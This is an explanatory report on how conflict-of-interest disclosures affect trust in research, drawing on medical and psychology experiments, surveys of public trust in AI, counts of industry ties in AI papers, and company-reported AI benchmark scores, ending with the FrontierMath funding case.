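Researchers in medicine and psychology have run experiments to find out how people respond when they learn who paid for a study. They typically show people the same research with different funders assigned at random, so any difference in belief must come from the funder's name. Belief usually falls when the funder is a company. But the drop disappears in some of the more realistic tests, and in some experiments people who were told about a conflict of interest ended up worse off than people who were not.

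### When a company's name lowers belief

Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, gave 269 American internists short summaries of invented trials of invented drugs. Each doctor read three summaries, according to *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, a post on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist. The summaries varied at random in the trial's funder and its rigor, which depended on such things as blinding, sample size and the number of patients who dropped out. Some summaries named no funder, some named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, and some named one of the world's twelve largest drug companies.

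The doctors distinguished between more and less rigorous trials. They were 36% less likely to say they would prescribe the drug after reading about a low-rigor trial than after a medium-rigor one, as the medical news site MDedge reported. Industry funding had nearly as large an effect. The doctors were 32% less likely to say they would prescribe the drug when industry had funded the trial than when the summary named no funder, and about half as willing to prescribe it as when the NIH had funded the trial.

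The doctors discounted industry-funded trials by similar amounts whether the trials were rigorous or poor. This is a little surprising, because a large blinded trial gives its sponsor fewer chances to bias the result. But even with a well-designed trial, a company can withhold data, leave unfavorable trials unpublished or hire a ghostwriter, and the abstract may not show it. The Incidental Economist post suggests that a discount could be rational for this reason, but warns that some notorious cases don't show that industry trials are more biased overall, or by how much. Kesselheim worried that this much skepticism could slow the adoption of good drugs. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a physician's post on the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s blog, took the doctors' side.

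Members of the public react to a company's involvement before a study has any results. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) recruited 526 American adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. Each read about a planned project on whether small amounts of trans fat in food harm health. The project's partners were one of the fifteen possible combinations of the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Participants then rated the project's fairness on a seven-point scale, judging for example whether the partners would "hide important findings if they don't support their organizations".

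Including Kellogg's lowered the fairness rating by 0.92 points. In a second experiment, 627 people read about a project on the possible health benefits of genetically modified grain, and including Kellogg's lowered the rating by 0.73 points.

Adding respectable partners made up for only part of this. In the first experiment, a project with Kellogg's alone scored 3.64, and one with Kellogg's and all three other partners scored 4.56. The lowest score for any project without Kellogg's was 4.86. Adding Purdue or the government agency made no reliable difference, though the researchers had expected a university to help. Adding the advocacy group raised the rating by 0.41 points in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second.

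Participants who expected a project to be less fair were also less willing to base their diet on its results and less likely to want the government to pay attention to them. Once Besley and colleagues accounted for perceived fairness, Kellogg's involvement had no further effect on either response. People seemed to object to what they expected the company to do to the research, so safeguards might restore their trust, though the design could not prove that expectations about fairness caused the other attitudes.

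In a third experiment, 222 people described the trans fat project's strengths and weaknesses in their own words. When Kellogg's was a partner, 77% wrote something negative, compared with 28% when it was not. But 54% of those who read about Kellogg's also wrote something positive. The choice of partners explained only 15% of the variation in fairness ratings in the first experiment and 9% in the second.

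*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* describes a randomized trial in which Dutch psychiatrists read an abstract about an invented antipsychotic drug. Learning that industry had funded the research did not change how reliable or relevant they found the results. They were more critical when the abstract reported a positive outcome, whoever had funded it. Psychiatrists who saw drug company representatives or received company money found the results more credible, and those with more scientific experience found them less credible. In economics, the survey by Barrios and colleagues also found that specialists were more lenient toward conflicts in their own field.

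Another randomized trial, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, found no evidence that such statements had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence in a study's conclusions.

### Peer reviewers who ignored disclosures

People in these experiments, including Kesselheim's internists, know that they are taking part in research, and some can guess what it is about. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, avoided this problem by running their experiment within the normal reviewing process of a journal, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Between June 2014 and January 2018, 838 reviewers wrote 3,041 reviews of 1,480 manuscripts. The journal's software sent about half of the reviewers an extra email with the authors' conflict of interest statements, while the other half reviewed without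 seeing them. Most manuscripts had reviewers from both groups, so the researchers could compare ratings of the same paper.

Showing reviewers the disclosure statements made no meaningful difference to their ratings. On a five-point scale of how desirable a paper was for publication, reviewers who saw the statements gave an average of 2.74 and those who did not gave 2.70. For papers with a declared conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85, so reviewers who knew about the conflict gave slightly higher ratings, if anything. The journal's editors had said that a difference of 0.4 points would change their decision on a paper, and the trial was more than large enough to detect a difference of that size.

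In a follow-up survey, most reviewers in the informed group remembered seeing the disclosures. Reviewers also said that conflicts mattered and that they could correct for those they knew about. Yet the scores they said they would have given without the information, or with it, hardly differed from their actual scores.

There are several possible explanations. Reviewers had the whole manuscript, so they could judge the methods directly and had less need to rely on the funder's name. The journal also didn't tell them what to do with a disclosure. John and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on whether a reviewer should respond by recommending rejection, checking the methods more closely or consulting another expert.

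Many of the declared conflicts were also mild. The journal's form counted almost any outside support as a conflict, and only 115 of the 525 manuscripts with a declared conflict reported money from a company. Reviewers mostly disagreed that authors with a declared conflict had "significant" conflicts, rating that statement 2.11 out of 5 on average. The results for company-funded papers are less certain because there were fewer of them, but they also make a drop as large as 0.4 unlikely.

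John and colleagues suspect that earlier experiments exaggerated the effect of disclosure. Doctors who read several abstracts in a row, each with a different funder, will almost certainly notice the funder, and they know that distrust is the socially acceptable response. In an earlier study that showed each participant a single abstract, funding information had no effect.

How prominently a tie is disclosed may therefore matter as much as the tie itself. A disclosure in small print can leave belief unchanged, even among experts who say they care about conflicts. The discount in Kesselheim's study is better evidence of how doctors respond when someone draws their attention to a funder than of how they ordinarily read journals.

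### Advisers who disclose and then exaggerate

Disclosure can also change the behavior of the person who makes it. The best-known evidence comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), in which students guessed the value of jars of coins. The full figures are in Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title.

The 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University took one of two roles. Estimators saw each jar of coins from about three feet away for ten seconds and earned more the closer their guess came to its value. Advisers examined the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote a suggested value for an estimator to read. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and half of these advisers' suggestions had a note underneath, in large bold type, disclosing this incentive to the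 estimator. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
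| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest inflated their suggestions, and inflated them about twice as much when the estimator knew about the conflict. Estimators who read the warning relied less on the advice, moving about $2.50 further from the suggestion than estimators who had no warning, but this did not offset the $4 increase in the suggestions.

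The result is harder to interpret than it looks because almost everyone undervalued the jars. Inflated advice pushed guesses up toward the truth, so an undisclosed conflict did the estimators no measurable harm. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, at $18.14, but individual guesses were further off because some estimators ignored the warning and others overreacted. The researchers also measured errors against the private estimates of advisers who were paid for accuracy. By that measure, the average error was $3.41 when advisers were paid for accuracy, $4.52 when they had a hidden conflict and $6.20 when the conflict was disclosed.

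A second experiment, with 261 participants, avoided the problem by using houses near the university that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, so an adviser who exaggerated risked losing the estimator's trust. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $236,000 if the estimator didn't know about the conflict, and about $255,000 if the adviser had to write it out by hand on the report. Estimators discounted disclosed advice significantly this time, but Cain found that disclosure affected earnings much as it had in the first experiment.

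The researchers offer two explanations. In strategic exaggeration, an adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice raises the number to make up for it. In moral licensing, an adviser who has given a warning feels less guilty about misleading someone. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both mechanisms in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

Estimators' failure to discount enough fits with research on anchoring, the tendency of people's guesses to drift toward a number they have just seen. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read that the figure came from someone trying to make them answer too high, or too low. Others read that it was random, or read a vague warning like those companies print on their documents.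 The false figures strongly influenced the answers, and none of the warnings made a detectable difference. A striking number from an interested source may influence readers in the same way, even after they decide not to believe it.

In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy repeated the coin jar task with advisers who had a reputation to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, but that it may also be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory experiments have produced mixed results on whether disclosure helps. They argue that the experiments where it helped often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas real bias is subtler. Cain has a stake in this argument because he co-wrote the experiments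 that found harm. The criticism is still reasonable, since people know how to respond to a liar but have more trouble with an honest expert whose judgment may be off by an unknown amount.

### Advice that people distrust and follow anyway

People sometimes follow advice more readily after learning that the adviser will profit from it. For the first experiment in *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain recruited 240 members of the public in a truck parked in Pittsburgh and put them in pairs. In each pair, an adviser recommended one of two lotteries and a chooser then picked one. Lottery A had clearly better prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. But most advisers would get a prize only if the chooser picked B. Some of these advisers had to disclose this in writing with their recommendation, and the others could not mention it.

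Most advisers with a conflict of interest recommended option B. When they did so without disclosing the conflict, 53% of choosers took B. When they disclosed it, 81% did, although these choosers trusted the advice less, were less pleased with their choice and felt less comfortable saying no. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, because the disclosure sounds like a request for a favor, which is awkward to refuse once both people know the adviser's interest.

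The researchers then changed the conditions to see what caused the pressure. The table shows the share of choosers who took the worse lottery after their adviser recommended it.

| Experiment | No disclosure | Disclosure by a third party | Disclosure by the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 53% | | 81% |
| With larger prizes | 36% | | 82% |
| With a third party | | 52% | 84% |
| With and without the adviser's knowledge | | 47% if the adviser did not know, 72% if the adviser knew | 92% |
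| Choice made in front of the adviser | 28% | | 88% |
| Choice made after the adviser had left | 15% | | 59% |

Larger prizes did not weaken the effect. Choosers' trust in the advice was about equally low whether the adviser or the experimenters told them about the conflict, but they gave in much less often when the experimenters told them. They gave in least when they believed the adviser didn't know they had been told.

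Privacy also helped, but only partly. Of the choosers who took the worse lottery in front of an adviser who had disclosed a conflict, 43% changed their minds once the adviser had left. But even people who made their only choice alone were four times as likely to take the worse lottery if the adviser had disclosed a conflict. Sah and colleagues attribute this to a lingering sense of obligation. Choosers may also have been influenced by the fact that the adviser would eventually learn their choice by receiving a voucher or not.

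Later work added two more reasons why a disclosure might increase an adviser's influence. In three experiments with medical scenarios and a field experiment with real money, *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) found that people worried that rejecting advice after a disclosure would signal distrust of the adviser. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that a disclosure by a blogger could make readers more confident in the blogger's expertise and easier to persuade, though the effect shrank when readers stopped to think about what the disclosure meant. Sah's review of this research, *The paradox of disclosure* (2023), describes both effects and argues that policy should aim to resolve conflicts as well as reveal them.

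### Whom Americans trust about AI

Surveys about AI show how much suspicion a report's author faces before anyone mentions a funder. From 17 to 23 February 2026, Pew Research Center asked American adults how much confidence they had in the US government "to regulate use of AI effectively" and in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly" (*In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026). According to The Next Web (2026), 67% had little or no confidence in the government and 59% had little or none in the companies.

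Democrats were more skeptical of the government than Republicans. Pew calls this a shift, although Democrats were already the less trusting party in a March 2025 Pew survey. According to the news site Mahoning Matters, that survey asked about 3,600 people how much they trusted the United States, the European Union and China "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively". Pew reported in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that 44% had at least some trust in the United States and 47% had little or none. Among Republicans, 54% had at least some trust, compared with 36% of Democrats.

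The two questions differ slightly, since one is about a government and the other is about a country alongside its rivals. A Republican administration was in office during both surveys, and some respondents were probably judging the president. A CBS News poll found a similar pattern. Most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, and Republicans were divided.

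Trust in AI itself also differs by party. In an Economist/YouGov poll from 13 to 16 February 2026, 58% of Americans trusted AI not much or not at all, and 35% a fair amount or a great deal (YouGov, 2026). Republicans trusted it more than Democrats or independents. But a person can trust a chatbot's answers and doubt its maker's safety claims, or the reverse, so the poll is weak evidence of how people would receive research on AI.

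In the survey closest to this subject, researchers affiliated with the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a national sample how they perceived AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. The questions covered credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society. ScienceBlog reports that AI scientists came last and that the data come from surveys of thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025. The main cause was concern that AI research has dangerous unintended consequences.

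The lead author, Dror Walter, told ScienceBlog that AI "has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet". The party differences in the Pew surveys don't contradict this, because those surveys asked about regulators rather than scientists. If Walter is right, AI evaluators still have a chance of being believed by people in both parties, which climate scientists have largely lost.

Another Annenberg question came closer to asking about conflicts of interest. In February 2024, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2024) asked 1,555 people how much they trusted AI scientists, scientists, climate scientists and medical scientists "to act in the best interest of people like you", on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all".

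None of these questions distinguishes between the kinds of people who study AI. "AI scientists" could mean OpenAI employees, university professors, government testers or staff at a nonprofit such as METR, and respondents may have had any of them in mind. The surveys therefore can't show whether the public would believe a nonprofit's report on a company's model more than the company's own. Widespread doubt about both companies and government suggests that an outsider might have an advantage, as the Union of Concerned Scientists did in Besley's experiments, but that advantage might disappear if people learned that the outsider's donors own shares in the company.

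We also can't infer how people treat a company's particular claims from their low confidence in companies. Someone who thinks OpenAI is irresponsible might dismiss its assurance that a model is safe but immediately believe its report that a model is dangerous.

### What may carry over to research on AI

No published experiment appears to have varied the funder of an AI study, forecast or evaluation and measured how much people believed it. Researchers could do this cheaply by showing people the same chart of AI progress and crediting it at random to a company, a government institute, a nonprofit with no industry donors, or a nonprofit that relies on gifts from Anthropic employees. Until someone does, any estimate of how much such funding ties reduce public trust in AI evaluators has to rely on research on other subjects.

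The difference between prominent and unobtrusive disclosure probably does carry over, since it depends on how people read rather than on the topic. A reader who finds a funding statement at the end of a long technical report may hardly react, like the emergency medicine reviewers. A reader who first hears of the same report from an article about its donors is more like Kesselheim's internists. An evaluator could therefore disclose a tie for years without losing trust, then lose a lot of it in a week when someone else writes about the tie.

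Distrust of a funder lowers the credibility of good and bad studies alike, and this may be a bigger problem for AI evaluators than it was for drug trials. Internists gave trials credit for rigorous methods, even while marking them down for their sponsor. Most people who read about AI can't judge a benchmark's design, so they have little reason to trust a study if they distrust its funder. Careful methods would then make an evaluator more credible mainly to other specialists.

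It is less clear that the drop would be the same size for AI research. Readers who learn that Kellogg's is helping to study trans fat assume that the company would prefer reassuring results. With AI, readers disagree about whether a funder would want the risks played down or exaggerated. The two groups could react to the same disclosure in opposite ways, so the average effect in an experiment could be close to zero even though both had changed their minds. To detect this, an experimenter would have to ask participants which result they thought the funder preferred.

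Medical researchers have mostly tested how people react to direct company funding. They have not tested reactions to an AI evaluator that takes no company money but needs the company's permission to see its models, or whose largest donor invested in the company years ago. Readers may not care about such indirect ties, or may find them more suspicious because they are harder to explain.

Research on advisers applies only partly to AI evaluators. Evaluators don't earn more when a particular reader makes a mistake, and people who publish under their own names for years have more to lose from exaggerating than a student in a coin-jar experiment. But moral licensing doesn't depend on payment. A researcher who has candidly disclosed friendships at Anthropic may feel that readers have been warned and word the summary less carefully. Nobody has tested whether this happens.

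The pressure to go along with a conflicted adviser depends on some personal contact, so it probably doesn't affect people who read about AI in the news. It might affect an official briefed in person by an evaluator, or a company executive deciding whether to hire one. In the lottery experiments, people resisted bad advice better when they learned of the conflict from a third party and decided alone. An official could apply this by having an assistant look up an evaluator's ties before the meeting and by deciding after the evaluator has left.

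The expertise effect may be the most relevant to AI, because many of the evaluators' conflicts are also qualifications. Readers who learn that an evaluator's staff used to work at OpenAI also learn that the staff know how OpenAI works. Readers who learn that a company gave the evaluator months of access to unreleased models also learn that the evaluator has seen things its critics have not. If people read these disclosures as quickly as they read a blog, the same facts that should make them careful could raise their trust in the evaluator.

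## How common industry ties are in published research, and whether sponsored findings differ

Readers who discount company-funded research assume that company money changes what researchers find. Researchers have counted the AI papers with company ties several times and reached very different answers. The best evidence on whether papers with such ties reach different results still comes from medicine.

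### Company ties in AI papers

Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, studied natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They downloaded nearly everything in the field's main archive since 2000, discarded unusable files, and searched the author affiliations in the remaining 58,687 papers for company names and abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "GmbH". They found that 27.65% of the papers had at least one author with a company affiliation. The yearly share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was above a third in 2024. Such papers were most common at the leading conferences, making up 35% of papers at EMNLP and 32% at ACL, compared with 18% at workshops.

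Bosten and Kleinberg use the term "conflict of interest" broadly, for every industry affiliation, though they don't claim that conflicts are a problem in themselves. A Google engineer who publishes a translation method and lists Google under their name has disclosed the tie, and may care no more about the result than any other scientist. Counting affiliations also misses a professor whose laboratory depends on Google grants but whose only affiliation is a university.

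Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, instead measured company funding, using the funders named in papers' acknowledgments. Among about 49,800 papers at ten leading AI conferences, the share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. At EMNLP and ACL, the share was 11% between 2018 and 2022, about a third of the share Bosten and Kleinberg found at the same two conferences over a longer period. Much of the gap probably comes from company employees, who seldom thank their own employer for a grant, so both figures can be fair descriptions of the field.

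Neither method would detect the ties that critics of AI evaluators complain about most. Gnewuch and Ruas classed a funder as industry only if it was neither public nor nonprofit. By that rule, a paper that Epoch AI wrote with a grant from Coefficient Giving would count as having no industry funding, even though the couple who provide most of Coefficient's money invested in Anthropic.

### The comparison with tobacco

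For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the websites and CVs of computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants and awards from 14 technology companies. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received company money directly at some point. The share rose to 84% when they also counted support during graduate study and past jobs, including internships. Of 33 professors who had written about the ethics of AI, 32 had at least one of these ties.

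These figures are very uncertain, because another 118 professors had published too little about their funding to be classified. The share with direct funding could be anywhere from 29%, if none of them had taken company money, to 73%, if all of them had. Abdalla and Abdalla also warn that the four elite universities they studied don't represent all of academia.

By 1954, research linking smoking to lung cancer had reached the public, and cigarette sales were falling. The tobacco companies responded with a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with the people who protect public health. They also set up a research committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 the Council boasted of more than $130 million in support for independent research and nearly 2,600 published papers.

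Most of the tobacco companies' grant money went to research unrelated to the health effects of smoking. The people choosing the projects, often lawyers, turned down proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous and sought out studies that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. The companies then used the grants in court as proof of their social responsibility. Their motives stayed hidden until lawsuits exposed internal documents in the 1990s. The case is relevant here because much of the research was sound, and the industry could mislead the public without paying anyone to falsify a result.

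Abdalla and Abdalla saw a pattern similar to the tobacco industry's when technology companies began to fund institutes and conferences on AI ethics after public opinion turned against them. But they had no internal documents like those from the tobacco lawsuits, so they did not claim that the companies meant to influence academics. They also conceded that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that a smoker's death is easier to demonstrate than damage to a democracy. They chose the comparison partly because tobacco provokes disgust, since academics who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway research. The tobacco history is a good guide to what an industry can do with research grants, but it is weak evidence that AI companies are doing the same.

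### Ties that authors leave out

All these counts depend on what authors choose to disclose. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues examined this problem in social media research in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025). They noted that Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who received Meta grants or fellowships, but a search of a large publication database found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta funding. This is a rough measure because it compares people with papers, and some recipients may have published nothing relevant. The researchers blamed weak norms and guessed that most academics think their own ties are too minor to mention.

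In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records to see whether each author had worked for, received funding from or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the three to five years that the journals' own rules cover. They found a tie for 49% of the articles, but a reader could have identified one from the article itself in only 20%. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

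The definition of a tie is broad. Joint work was the most common kind, and someone who had written a paper with a Microsoft researcher counts as tied even if the new article is about Twitter. But the count is also too low in one respect, because public records miss much of the funding. The researchers checked journal editors' CVs and found that these records had captured only 14% of the years in which companies funded those editors. They did not release their data, because it would identify individuals, so outsiders cannot easily check the classifications. They disclosed their own ties, including Microsoft funding for a center that two of them belong to.

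About a third of the academic editors who handled the articles also had industry ties, as did 30% of the 82 reviewers who let the journals print their names. The researchers estimate from this that at most one article in five was free of industry ties from writing to acceptance. That estimate is less certain than the count of authors with ties, because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the few who gave their names.

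### A policy paper whose authors had companies

In September 2024, while California's governor was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that "highly committal policy" should require evidence of risk that meets a high standard. The first page listed one affiliation for each author, always a university or a nonprofit or public research institute.

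Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, pointed out that five of the 17 authors also had for-profit affiliations that the paper did not state. Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta, and the other four had co-founded companies: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale), Percy Liang (Together.ai) and Gaël Varoquaux (:probabl.). Future AI regulation could affect any of these companies. Casper and colleagues argued that a policymaker who knew this might have read the paper very differently, and compared calls for more evidence to the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries.

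The 17 do not appear to have replied in print. In October 2024, before the criticism appeared, they had added a note that "several authors have unlisted affiliations" and that the views were personal, but it named no companies. The acknowledgments in a July 2025 expansion of their argument listed company ties for Li, Stoica and Liang, and for several original authors whom Casper and colleagues had not named, though some of those ties may have begun after the first paper.

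Casper and colleagues are right about the disclosure. An official reading the paper would have seen only "Stanford University", even though being a company's co-founder is hardly a secret. It is much less clear that the ties shaped the argument. Bommasani and colleagues also supported transparency requirements for advanced models and suggested a registry of them, which companies would not obviously welcome. Arvind Narayanan, who is one of the 17 but not one of the five, had argued in his own book against acting on speculative estimates of AI risk. Casper and colleagues also thank Rishi Bommasani and Dawn Song, both among the 17, for discussions, which suggests a disagreement among colleagues more than the exposure of a lobbying campaign.

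### Drug trials that companies paid for

Comparing thousands of drug trials might show whether company ties change conclusions, which a single paper can't. Most trial reports name their funders, and trials of similar drugs are often alike enough to compare. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined studies that had made such comparisons for drugs and medical devices. It is a review from Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the review included 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials.

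Lundh and colleagues reported risk ratios, which are the share of industry-sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with it. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favor the sponsor | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Overall conclusions favor the sponsor | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
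| Results on harms favor the sponsor | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |

If half of independent trials favored a drug, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of sponsored trials did. In the earlier calculation, b was the probability that a group reports the welcome answer whatever its test shows. Here b would be 0.27, which would cut the weight of a favorable report in that example from 8 to about 2.5. If only 30% of independent trials favored the drug, b would be 0.12 and the weight about 4. Both values of b assume that bias explains the whole gap between sponsored and independent trials.

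Poor methods did not explain the gap. Reviewers of medical evidence use a standard checklist for risk of bias, which covers, for instance, whether patients were assigned to treatments at random and whether many dropped out. Sponsored trials did about as well as others on most items and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. The checklist assesses how well researchers carried out a trial, so a trial can pass every item and still favor the sponsor because the sponsor chose a weak treatment for comparison, or an outcome on which its drug was likely to do well.

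Lundh and colleagues therefore concluded that the checklist cannot detect an existing industry bias. In a press release that Medical Xpress published as *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), senior author Lisa Bero said the review provided "definitive evidence" of bias. The review's own grades of moderate and low are more cautious.

### Other explanations for the gap

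A gap between sponsored and independent findings can have several causes, and only some are bias in the usual sense. For example, the products tested may differ. A company might pay for a large trial only after earlier work suggests that the drug is effective, while a public funder might test more doubtful treatments. Sponsored trials would then succeed more often even if everyone were honest.

Two findings suggest that better products don't fully explain why sponsored studies report more favorable findings. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies were less likely to have conclusions that agreed with their own results, with a risk ratio of 0.83 across six papers. A better drug would improve the results and justify better conclusions, so it would not explain a mismatch between them. The other finding comes from reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight, which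 all assessed the same kind of product. In *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favorable results, compared with one of 23 reviews without industry sponsorship. Most reviews in both groups had a high risk of bias. But with only four sponsored reviews, one different result would change the comparison considerably.

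The choice of question and method can also make sponsored findings differ. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from Meta, whose researchers accepted a lenient threshold for statistical significance in a study of the platform's benefits to well-being. A later collaboration with academics, on the 2020 US election, used stricter corrections. It found that people who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Trump, a result that was significant at the usual threshold before correction but not after. Stricter corrections make sense in a study that tests many outcomes, so each decision was defensible. But a company free to choose its standard each time can end up with a flattering set of results.

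A company can also fund scientists whose methods already suit it, without needing to change their minds. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, drug companies once supported heart researchers whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and many became prominent with that funding. In a later count, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. They could not tell whether the companies changed what scientists studied or backed those who already preferred to study users.

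The last cause is selective publication. Facebook employees published a study in which banning several key accounts reduced hate speech, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no company study of a measure that failed. Readers can't tell from published papers how many studies went unpublished. Published papers also don't always describe the sponsor's role. In *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, a study of 192 trials of cholesterol drugs, only 20 of the 95 trials with declared industry funding described what the sponsor did. In 19 of those 20, the sponsor had taken part, for example by supplying the drug, analyzing the data or helping to write the paper.

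*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials that all had some industry sponsorship, so even its comparison group had industry ties. Results favored the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. The difference suggests that the amount of company control might matter, but the trials were all among the most cited, and journals and readers may prefer positive results.

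### Scores that AI companies report

Research on AI models could avoid one of these problems. Medical researchers usually have to compare different trials, but once a company has released a model, an outsider can rerun the company's benchmark on the same model. The quality of the product can't explain a difference between the company's score and the outsider's. Nobody appears to have pooled company-reported and independent scores across many models, as Lundh and colleagues pooled drug trials, though several recent studies address part of the question.

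The closest study is *One prompt is not enough* (2026), which concerns embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that computers can compare meanings. The researchers ran the models many times with differently worded instructions and compared the scores with those reported by developers. For most models, the reported score was above the median of these runs. The researchers liken this to p-hacking, which is trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives a significant result, but they note that it can happen innocently. A developer may report the score from the wording that worked best during development, and users would presumably want that wording too. The study shows that developers' scores are optimistic, but not whether developers with more money at stake exaggerate more.

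*The novelty exposed* (2026) found that only eight of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, included any third-party evaluation. Companies usually compare a new model with its rivals, and the source of the rivals' scores matters as much as the source of their own. Eight reports retested every model under the same conditions, while 22 copied some or all of the rivals' scores from elsewhere. When scores are copied, a lead may come from the model or from differences in how each team ran the test.

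*Made in Hungary* (2026) found problems with how the developers of two Hungarian language models tested them. ChatPULI's developers had included 7,344 items from a benchmark in its training data, which inflates scores on that benchmark, but they disclosed this. Racka's developers tested it on the benchmark's public practice questions instead of the hidden ones used for the official ranking, and mentioned this only in a table caption. They had also modified the scoring programs without explaining how.

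Ordinary variation can cause a gap between a company's score and an outsider's, even without bias. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on how developers train language models, reports that repeated runs of most tests in one project, Olmo 3, had standard deviations of between 0.25 and 1.5 points, even with an identical setup. Different prompts or settings can move a score further. A company's score that is one point above an outsider's is therefore very weak evidence of bias by itself. Repeated small gaps in the company's favor, if someone collected them, would be stronger evidence.

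This is good evidence that readers shouldn't compare scores from different companies' announcements, but much weaker evidence that commercial interest inflates those scores. The best-known gap between a company's score and an outside evaluator's is a single case, OpenAI's o3 model on Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark.

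## The FrontierMath case: a benchmark paid for by a company it tested

In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of hard math problems that more than 60 mathematicians wrote for testing AI models. The problems were unpublished, so they could not have been in any model's training data. The best models of the time solved no more than 2% of them.

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath. The same day, Epoch posted a fifth version of its paper on the benchmark, with a new line thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, that line brought OpenAI's role to light. In January 2025 a contractor on the project complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement.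 Most of them had believed that only Epoch would use their work.

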